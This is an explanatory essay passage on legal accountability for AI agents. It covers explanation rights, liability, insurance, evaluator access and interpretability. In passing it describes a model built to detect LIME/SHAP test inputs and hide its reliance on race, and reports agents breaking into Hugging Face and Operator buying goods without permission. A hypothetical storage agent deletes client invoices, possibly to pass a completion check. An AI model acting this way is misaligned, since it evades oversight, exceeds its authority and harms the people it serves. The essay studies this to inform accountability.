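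In December 2026, lenders did not yet have to meet the first three of these duties. The duties were due to apply to credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this law was already in force by 29 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A model used to decide mortgage applications therefore need not keep a log under Article 12 until December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the deferral does not cover the transparency duties of developers whose systems interact directly with people, so users must already be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

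Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth, so its right to an explanation appears to have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems has been postponed. A lender could therefore argue that the right applies to nothing until December 2027.

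The invoice client would gain nothing under either reading, because the Act does not list clearing disks in an ordinary office as a high-risk use.

### A refused phone contract

People in Europe have an older right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, tried to use it after a mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked the credit firm how it had reached her score, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

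An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had already explained itself. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to tell CK. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check hers against them.

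In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must give the explanation even if its system is complex. If the score sent to CK, the person scored, differed from the one the phone operator had used, the firm had to explain how it had reached the score the operator used.

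The word "actually" matters most here, because it rules out giving a merely plausible account of how such systems tend to work. The Court did not have to say what principles a neural network applies, but it suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can do that truthfully with a model it doesn't understand, by running the model again with a higher income. But this describes how the model behaves, which may not be the same as the principles it applied, and some company will eventually have to argue that the difference doesn't matter. If it loses, the natural conclusion is that it should not have used the model for that purpose.

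Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests in each case. The GDPR therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This seems a good answer to the trade-secret objection, because it protects real secrets without letting the company decide what counts as one.

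The right covers only decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing, so it would not help a business that had lost its invoices, or an applicant whose file a loan officer had properly considered.

### Two true reasons for one refusal

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected credit applicants in the United States to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and they may not simply tell the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

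The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to opaque models in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if the lender then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own method is no defence. In 2023 it added that lenders can't simply tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of their spending habits, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

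The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only explained. The Bureau has since cut back its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025, but the duty does not depend on any circular.

An old-fashioned scorecard gave each factor its own points, so lenders could easily find the reasons for a credit decision. A neural network doesn't score each factor separately, so lenders use explanation methods that estimate how much each input mattered. These methods can disagree even when each one works correctly.

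Suppose a lender's model accepts applicants who score 620 or more. It behaves as if everyone starts with 700 points and loses:

- 60 points for having any late payments, however many
- 2 points for each percentage point by which debt repayments exceed 30% of income
- 20 more points if there are late payments and repayments also exceed 40% of income

The lender does not know this rule and can only enter applications and read the scores. An applicant who has three late payments and spends 50% of their income on debt scores 700 − 60 − 40 − 20 = 580, and the lender refuses the loan.

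One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The lender picks a comparison applicant, here someone with no late payments and repayments at 30% of income, who would score 700. It then switches that applicant's factors to the real applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points lost from switching each factor.

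| Order of switching | Points lost to late payments | Points lost to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 60 | 60 |
| Debt first | 80 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 50 |

By this method, the main reason for the refusal was late payments.

Another popular method, LIME, makes small changes to the application and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Suppose it varies the number of late payments from two to four, and debt repayments from 45% to 55% of income. Within these ranges, the number of late payments makes no difference to the score, while each extra percentage point of debt repayments lowers it by 2 points. By this method, the main reason was debt, and late payments did not matter.

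Neither result is a mistake, because SHAP compared the applicant with somebody else, while LIME measured what would happen if the applicant changed slightly. SHAP alone can give both answers, depending on the comparison applicant. If that applicant has one late payment, and so scores 640, SHAP assigns all 60 lost points to debt. The commentary to Regulation B left the choice of comparison open long before anyone used neural networks for lending. It lets a lender compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed or for all applicants.

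A lender can list both factors when its model uses only two, but when the model uses several hundred inputs and there is room for about four reasons, the choice of explanation method may decide which ones the applicant learns about. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that widely used methods often disagree in practice and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. A lender with something to hide could therefore choose the method that gives the most innocent-looking reasons.

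A firm could also cheat more directly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that based its decisions on race when given real records. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by testing it on artificial records. The model detected many of these and used a harmless factor instead of race, so the explanations often named the harmless factor. A regulator would have a better chance of catching this by changing one fact at a time in real applications.

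If a model has no labelled reasons, the most defensible reason to give is one that someone else can check. In the example, the lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if repayments had been 40% of income, since 700 − 60 − 20 = 620. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this, and the applicant can act on it. The lender would also have approved the loan without the late payments, but the applicant can't undo those. Regulation B does not require this kind of statement, and its commentary does not even require a lender to explain why a factor counted against someone.

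This is harder to do for the storage agent. A credit model has a fixed list of inputs to vary, but the agent had an instruction, thousands of file names and the results of its own earlier commands. An investigator might find that the agent would have kept a folder if its name had been clearer, or deleted different files if asked for "more space". Dozens of such statements could be true without any of them being the principal reason. The agent's written reasoning may contain a single explanation, but whether such text can be trusted is disputed.

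### Letting outsiders look

Companies could instead let independent experts examine the system. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, dated 28 July 2026 on its *Updates* page. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what the agents did, under what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived anyone or colluded. The investigators would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

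For this, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models, recreate the incident, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, developers would also remove some of the data and train again to see whether the behaviour disappears. In the invoice case, a search of the training data might show that the agent had often scored highly by lowering a storage figure. That would be much better evidence than the firm's log, and only the developer could provide it.

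METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but it had much less time for the Hugging Face incident. According to the investigators' statement, as reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on a single week in July. Earlier incidents during training were outside their remit, so they could not carry out much of the search for causes that METR had proposed.

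Since then, two developers have given evaluators more regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

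The terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn. Those for METR at Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Apollo Research describes its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

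| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
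| What the evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether they consider a redaction justified | How redactions affect their conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. OpenAI cannot suppress a finding from Apollo just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask its assessors to delay publication.

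Even under good terms, an independent assessment can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, not just information in a few preset categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers can't check the reasoning for themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

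OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but regards the terms as a retreat from the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

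In CK's case, the Court of Justice left the decision about secrecy to a court or regulator. Under these agreements, the company under examination requests the redactions, and an assessor who objects has few ways to appeal. Transluce can appeal to a committee that is independent of OpenAI's management but part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. The agreements don't give a client with missing invoices a right to see anything.

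### What it costs, and whether people do better

Full investigations are far too expensive for most harms. Two months of work by a small team could cost a large part of the client's $400,000. But a developer whose agent causes such losses for many customers has far more at stake, and one investigation could help all of those customers. So it makes sense to require basic records from everyone, reasons for decisions that seriously affect people, and a search for causes when a failure is severe or recurs.

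Basic records also cost money to keep. A detailed log of an agent's work, for example, may contain confidential files that someone has to protect. In the invoice case, however, the expense would have been worthwhile, because investigators need a copy of the disk as the agent found it, and that copy would have included the invoices.

Another objection is that people don't know their own reasons either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported that shoppers asked to judge four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference. A loan officer who says he refused an applicant because of her debts may be just as mistaken. If the law accepts reasons like these from people, it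 may seem unfair to expect better from a machine.

The comparison weakens the claim that unreadable software is uniquely objectionable, since banks relied for centuries on loan officers whose minds were also unreadable. But it also suggests that nobody should accept a reason just because it sounds sensible. A model is easier to check than a person because a bank can run the same application through it a thousand times, changing one figure each time, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application and might let it influence later decisions.

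A stated reason is also useful as a commitment, even if it poorly describes what happened inside the person or system that made the decision. Suppose the lender tells one applicant that it would have approved the loan with repayments at 40% of income. If it then refuses a second applicant with the same payment history and repayments at 35%, that applicant can show the first applicant's letter and ask what was different.

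## The view that the law should name in advance who answers

Records and reasons help a client who can afford to investigate. A simpler approach is for the law to name the party that will answer for any harm before it happens. The client then has to show that the agent caused the loss, but can be paid without anyone working out what the agent's goal was. English councils handle parking penalties in much the same way, sending them to a car's registered keeper without asking who parked it or why.

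Strict and vicarious liability already make some of this inquiry unnecessary, but a claimant may still have to find out which of several companies to sue. Lawmakers and scholars have suggested making a designated firm, an insurer or fund, or the AI system itself answerable.

### A designated firm

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet that standard. The entity, in practice a company, should be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name must appear on a public register. For journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is in control, the government can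 also license an operator to detect and respond to problems.

This suits unreadable software because regulators can judge the driving without working out why the software drove that way. If an authorised car runs a red light, that alone entitles the government to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulators may ask why the car did it, but they don't have to establish whether the software misread the light or had learned to run red lights to save time. The company that stands to lose the authorisation also has the engineers and data to find the cause. Separate government inspectors can also investigate a crash to learn what caused it, but not to assign blame.

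The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also protects the "user-in-charge", a person who could take control of the car but is not driving it. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car needs to hand back control, it issues a "transition demand", and the protection ends when the time allowed for a response runs out. The protection doesn't cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the person chose to leave, or someone who tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to. A defendant who relies on the protection must prove they were the user-in-charge at the time, so records are still needed, but only to show who was driving.

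The designated company faces regulatory penalties rather than taking over the driver's guilt. It can also commit a separate offence by withholding safety information or giving false information. If the company breaks a requirement and road users suffer as a result, the government can issue a redress notice. The harm can be as slight as "annoyance", according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide to the legislation by the law firm CMS.

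Most of this was not yet in force in June 2026, including the rules on designated companies and the protection for users. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. It published only a draft that month, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft would require cars to drive as well as a careful and competent person. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

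The part of the Act that creates permits for driverless passenger services has mostly been in force since 15 May 2026, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains. But London's first paid service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched on 3 September, did not use one of these permits. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that the cars have ordinary private-hire licences. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel and remain legally responsible even while the software drives. This arrangement also settles in advance who answers, but it chooses the person with the least influence over how the software behaves. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched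 in Europe.

It would be harder to designate a firm for the storage agent. A car's authorisation specifies which automated features it covers, and where and when they may operate, but the invoice firm can rewrite its agent's instructions, connect it to another folder or switch to a different model in an afternoon. The developer never saw the agent's permissions and the firm never saw its training, so whichever one the law named would have to answer for the other's work. Lawmakers could make the developer answer for the agent as supplied and the firm for the access it granted, but the client would then have to find out which of them caused the loss, and the rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

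### An insurer that pays first

British law avoids this difficulty for self-driving cars by making the insurer pay before the companies argue over liability. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage. The insurer can then claim from any other person who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. If the victim was partly at fault, the insurer pays correspondingly less.

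Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that these rules, in force since April 2021, make the insurer strictly liable. Without them, an injured pedestrian might have to work out which company in a corporate group was responsible and then pursue it abroad. Product liability claims in the UK are also expensive and seldom succeed. In Goudkamp's view, the drawback is that British premium payers bear the cost unless the insurer recovers it, even when a foreign company was responsible.

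The unreadable software matters again when the insurer tries to recover its payment from the manufacturer. The insurer acquires only the claim the victim had, so it still has to prove a defect or a fault. But an insurer can hire engineers, and the victim already has the money while the insurer and the manufacturer argue.

A direct copy of the 2018 Act would not help the client with the missing invoices. The Act covers death, injury and property damage, but not purely economic loss or property in the insured person's custody, and the invoices were in the firm's custody. A version for AI agents would have to cover lost data expressly and require firms to buy the insurance.

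A fund could pay instead. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls no-fault compensation a "net" that pays victims quickly. The "stick" is ordinary liability, and the "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. The United States has had a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose. People generally have to apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, so the scheme combines a net with some immunity.

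A fund could also cover losses too small for a lawsuit. In one of Haykel's cases, from 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator used the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money to buy eggs for $31.43 without his permission. No lawyer would take that to court, but if the same fault cost a million customers the same amount, the total would be over $31 million.

### Pricing a new risk

Insurers need to estimate losses before they can set a premium, and new systems have little claims history, though self-driving cars have some. The Department for Transport cites research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by cars from the American company Waymo. The research found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The London Assembly Transport Committee cautions that safety results from American cities may not hold on London's streets.

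For an office agent, an insurer could start with an estimate from tests and similar software, then adjust it as claims arrive. Actuaries call this credibility weighting:

new estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × starting estimate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of policy-years observed (one firm insured for one year is one policy-year), and *k* measures how much the insurer trusts its starting estimate. Suppose the insurer first estimates a 2% yearly chance of a $400,000 loss and sets *k* at 300. It would charge $8,000 before adding expenses. After 200 policy-years it has seen 10 losses, a rate of 5%.

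- Z = 200 / (200 + 300) = 0.4
- New estimate = 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.2%
- New premium = 0.032 × $400,000 = $12,800

The insurer has learned that the agent is more dangerous than it looked without learning what the agent is pursuing.

Losses that happen together are a harder problem. If each of 10,000 firms faced an independent 2% chance of a loss, the insurer would see between 170 and 230 losses in most years. But the firms use copies of the same agent, so any harmful behavior it learned in training is in every copy. If an update raised the chance to 20%, the insurer would face about 2,000 losses totaling $800 million, after collecting $80 million in premiums.

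An insurer could limit how many customers of one model it covers, or cap its payments, but a cap would leave some victims without full compensation. Under American nuclear law, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute afterwards. AI developers could have a similar duty, which would reduce the need to guess the right premium in advance.

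### Whether insurance makes firms careless

A firm that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. The confirmation step from the negligence example costs $3,000 a year and reduces the chance of losing $400,000 from 2% to 0.2%. Whether the firm adds the step depends on its insurance terms. The table assumes that premiums equal expected payments. It also assumes, except in the last row, that the insurer charges the same whether or not the firm adds the step.

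| Insurance terms | Yearly cost without the step | Yearly cost with the step | Does the firm add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $8,000 | $3,800 | Yes |
| Full cover | $8,000 | $11,000 | No |
| Firm pays the first $50,000 of a loss | $8,000 | $10,100 | No |
| Firm pays the first $200,000 of a loss | $8,000 | $7,400 | Yes |
| Full cover, with a lower premium for firms that have the step | $8,000 | $3,800 | Yes |

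The worry about carelessness is therefore justified for flat premiums, even with a modest excess. A premium that reflects the firm's precautions gives it as much incentive to be careful as having no insurance. To set such a premium, the insurer has to check that employees read the list before approving it, which takes some effort, but it doesn't have to understand the agent. A fund that charged every developer the same levy would have the defect of flat premiums on a larger scale, because a developer that trained its agents badly would pay no more than a careful one.

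### The AI system as an electronic person

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The most controversial was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

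A company is a legal person with no mind of its own, and people can sue it without identifying the employee at fault. An electronic person with money or insurance could likewise give the client a single defendant. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, describes a gap that such a person might fill. Under German law, a software agent cannot itself be liable for breaking a contract, so if the operator shows that it met its own duties, the other party bears the loss.

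Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, since the law creates legal personhood, but thought it a bad idea. People could use a robot to shield themselves from liability, and the people it harmed might find that it had no assets worth seizing. Courts also have no good way to punish a robot.

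Suppose the developer registers the storage agent as an electronic person with $100,000 in its account, and the law makes the agent alone liable. The client recovers $100,000 and bears the other $300,000. The firm and the developer also lose their reason to be careful. With only $100,000 at stake, the confirmation step would save $1,800 a year in expected payments and still cost $3,000, so neither would pay for it.

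Waltermann answers that the law can hold an AI system and people responsible together, so nobody needs to escape liability. She also argues that legal responsibility is a social construct that need not match any deeper fact, so AI systems can be liable even if they are not "real" agents. Both replies seem correct. But if the firm and the developer remain fully liable, the agent's account adds only a sum of money reserved for victims, which compulsory insurance would provide without creating a new kind of legal person. The European Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when it said in a resolution on civil liability that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

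### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, makes the narrower proposal that AI agents be "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for small children, who have rights but few duties. The article compares an agent to a knife that could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract, even though people normally blame the stabber and not the knife.

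Under this proposal, developers and users would remain accountable and would have to ensure that their agents refuse illegal orders. The case is strongest for high-stakes work, especially in government. The article leaves open whether the requirement should apply elsewhere, so it might not cover an office storage agent.

Many legal duties depend on a mental state, and the article offers several ways to apply them to an agent:

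| Approach | Applied to the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Infer knowledge from the information the agent received | It "knew" about the invoices if their file names were in its input |
| Infer intent from its instructions and training | It intended to free up storage, because the employee asked for that and its developer trained it to follow instructions |
| Use its chain of thought | A line such as "these are client records, but they are large" would be evidence of knowledge |
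| Use interpretability research | Investigators would look for internal activity that represents the client's loss as expected or wanted |
| Drop the mental element | It broke its duty if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm |

The article does not choose among these and suggests that courts could weigh all the evidence together. It borrows the method from work on corporate intent by Diamantis, one of the critics of electronic persons. The first approach is too broad, because a file name can be in the agent's input without affecting what it does. Dropping the mental element works best for a system nobody can read, but it brings the test close to ordinary negligence.

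Giving agents duties would remove the obstacle to vicarious liability, since an agent could then commit a wrong. If the storage agent had a duty not to destroy other people's records, the client could prove that the agent broke it and claim from the firm, even though the agent would still have no money.

The proposal is weaker on verification. The article contrasts a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves the person it works for. A henchman still obeys the law when breaking it brings no advantage, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, so in a test that offers no such advantage the two kinds of agent would behave identically. For high-stakes uses, the article suggests requiring deployers to show that an agent is law-following before they are allowed to use it. The question of what the agent wants would then arise before approval instead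 of after a harm, and deployers would have the same difficulty answering it as the researchers who studied o3.

### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have pre-emptively ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho enacted a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 by forbidding government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, went further. It proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying or owning property, while keeping responsibility for harm with people and companies.

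The enacted laws prevent a developer from setting up its agent as a defendant with $100,000 and no other assets, but they leave open whether the developer or the firm should pay instead. Their effect on the proposal in *Law-Following AI* is also uncertain, because a court would have to decide whether an agent with duties but no rights counts as a person.

### The deleted invoices under each rule

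The client's $400,000 loss involves a developer, a deployer (the firm) and a user (the employee). The developer and the firm could each have required approval before any deletion, but the employee chose neither the agent nor its permissions.

| Who must answer | Who pays the client first | Possible recovery | Who feels the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | From the firm, if it broke the terms of use | Mainly the developer |
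| The firm | The firm | From the developer, as far as their contract allows | Mainly the firm |
| The firm's insurer | The insurer | From the developer, if it was also liable to the client | The firm through its premium, and the developer if the insurer recovers |
| A fund with a flat levy | The fund | None, unless the law lets the fund sue | All contributors equally |
| The agent alone, with $100,000 | The agent's account, up to $100,000 | None | The client, for $300,000, and whoever supplied the account |

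If the firm pays first, its contract may stop it from passing the cost on. Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the firm pays $12,000 a year for the agent, it might recover $12,000 of the $400,000, which would have little effect on the developer. Under a rule modelled on the 2018 Act, the insurer would use the client's rights, not the firm's, so a limit that the client never agreed to should not bind the insurer. But the insurer could recover only if the client had a claim against the developer, and the client may have none if the loss is purely economic. To make developers bear such losses, lawmakers would have to give the insurer a claim against them for lost data.

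An insurer can also have reason to sue when a single firm doesn't. Suppose an investigation and lawsuit would cost $150,000 and have a 30% chance of proving that the developer was at fault. For one loss of $400,000, the expected recovery is $120,000, so suing isn't worth it. An insurer that has paid 50 such claims could recover $20 million. At the same odds, its expected recovery is $6 million, which justifies suing even if the larger case costs $1 million. If the insurer can't win, it can still charge more to firms that use the developer's agent, and the developer would then lose customers to safer competitors.

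For these reasons, compulsory insurance with premiums that reflect precautions looks like the best of the arrangements, if insurers can recover from developers. It pays the client first and gives both companies that could have prevented the loss a reason to prevent it.

The employee should seldom have to pay under any of these rules. The protection for the person in a self-driving car is a sensible model for limiting the employee's liability. An employee who gives an ordinary instruction would not have to reimburse the firm or its insurer, but one who deliberately switched off the confirmation step might.

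## Is there a fact about what a model wants, and can it be found?

Compulsory insurance would pay the client without anyone learning what the storage agent was pursuing. What the agent was pursuing matters again when the insurer tries to recover its money from the developer, or when a regulator has to decide whether an agent is safe to release. They can answer that question only if there is a fact about what the agent was pursuing and someone can find it. Philosophers doubted that there was such a fact decades before the first language model.

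### A network of 73 numbers

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. Suppose Alice goes to her office, wanting both to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could have taken her there, and people assume there is a fact about which one did. She may have gone only to see the assistant, even though the e-mails would have been reason enough on their own. This makes sense only if each belief or desire is a separate state with its own content, which can cause behaviour while the others play no part. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption "propositional modularity".

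They then trained a small network that seemed to have no such states. It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, with 73 adjustable numbers in all, and it learned to classify 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It also correctly classified some statements it hadn't been trained on, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. But no part of the network stood for "Dogs have fur" alone. Each answer depended on many of the numbers, and each number helped to store many statements. When the researchers trained a second network with one extra statement, "Fish have eggs", the two networks differed in many scattered places, and nobody could identify the part that stored the new statement.

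Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, then beliefs and desires do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. They did not claim that human memory does work like this. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls theirs the most widely debated argument from neural networks against the existence of beliefs and desires.

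The storage agent is in Alice's position. It may have deleted the invoices to free 50 GB or to pass an automatic completion check. If the same numbers are used for both goals and nobody could separate the two even in principle, then there is no answer to which goal caused the deletion. The agent would then be like Brooks's robots, which had no goal representation to read. A claimant who had to prove one purpose and exclude the other would then fail under any standard of proof.

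Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks stored statements separately in some hidden way, and they left it to critics to show that this was likely. Critics now have some evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment on a language model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers scrambled the model's activity for the words "Eiffel Tower", then restored it piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the right answer. Much of the effect came from one middle layer. When they adjusted that layer to make the model answer "Rome", it also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower.

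That looks much like changing one belief and leaving the rest alone, but the change worked in only one direction. A person with the new belief would complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the edited model did not. The model seems to store facts more separately than the 1990 network did, but less separately than ordinary psychology assumes.

Some critics had suggested that a belief might be the pattern of activity a network shows when it processes a statement. In another of their 1990 replies, Ramsey and colleagues objected that such a pattern lasts only a moment, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. This objection matters less for accountability than it did for philosophy, because an investigator needs to know what was active when the storage agent issued the delete command, rather than what its lasting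 beliefs were.

### Reading a belief and reading a goal

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of what an AI system believes, wants and considers likely. His sample comes from a chess program. It lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A log for the storage agent might contain:

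- Goal: 50 GB is free
- Judgement (90% confident): the folder "archive_2019" holds nothing that anyone needs
- Goal: delete "archive_2019"
- Action: delete "archive_2019"

With this log, a court could see that the agent had misjudged a folder and was not trying to harm the client. Nobody can produce such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

Finding the right concept inside a network is not enough to show what the model wants. Suppose researchers find that a pattern standing for invoices was active just before the agent deleted them. The pattern would also have been active if the agent had been trying to spare the invoices. Even a pattern that stood for the whole statement "the invoices will be gone" could reflect either a prediction or an aim. For a person, the law treats this as the difference between acting knowingly and acting purposely.

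Current methods are better at identifying a model's beliefs than its goals. In one method, probing, researchers train a simple classifier to recognise a fact from a network's internal activity. Researchers used it on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, and could tell from its activity which squares held black pieces. When they altered the activity so that a black piece registered as white, the network chose moves that fit a board with a white piece on that square, which shows that it was using the information. The researchers could train the classifier because they could check the right answer for every square against the board. They have no similar way to look up a network's goals.

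A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a very long list of features, nearly all of them inactive at any moment. One that Anthropic applied to a Claude model in 2024 had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning people could recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when the model flattered its user. Chalmers points out that a model can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so this feature may mark a habit rather than an aim.

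He also suggests a way to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in some sense, though few people think it has a mind. Researchers can look for goals in this minimal sense, which are roughly states that lead a system to act in ways that would bring about some outcome if its picture of the world were correct. This suits an inquiry into the invoices, because the client doesn't care whether the agent has experiences. But it has the same problem as inferring intent from behaviour. Chalmers admits that theories that define a state by its effects often allow several interpretations, and a state that leads to deletions could be a goal of freeing space or of passing the check.

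### A goal planted for others to find

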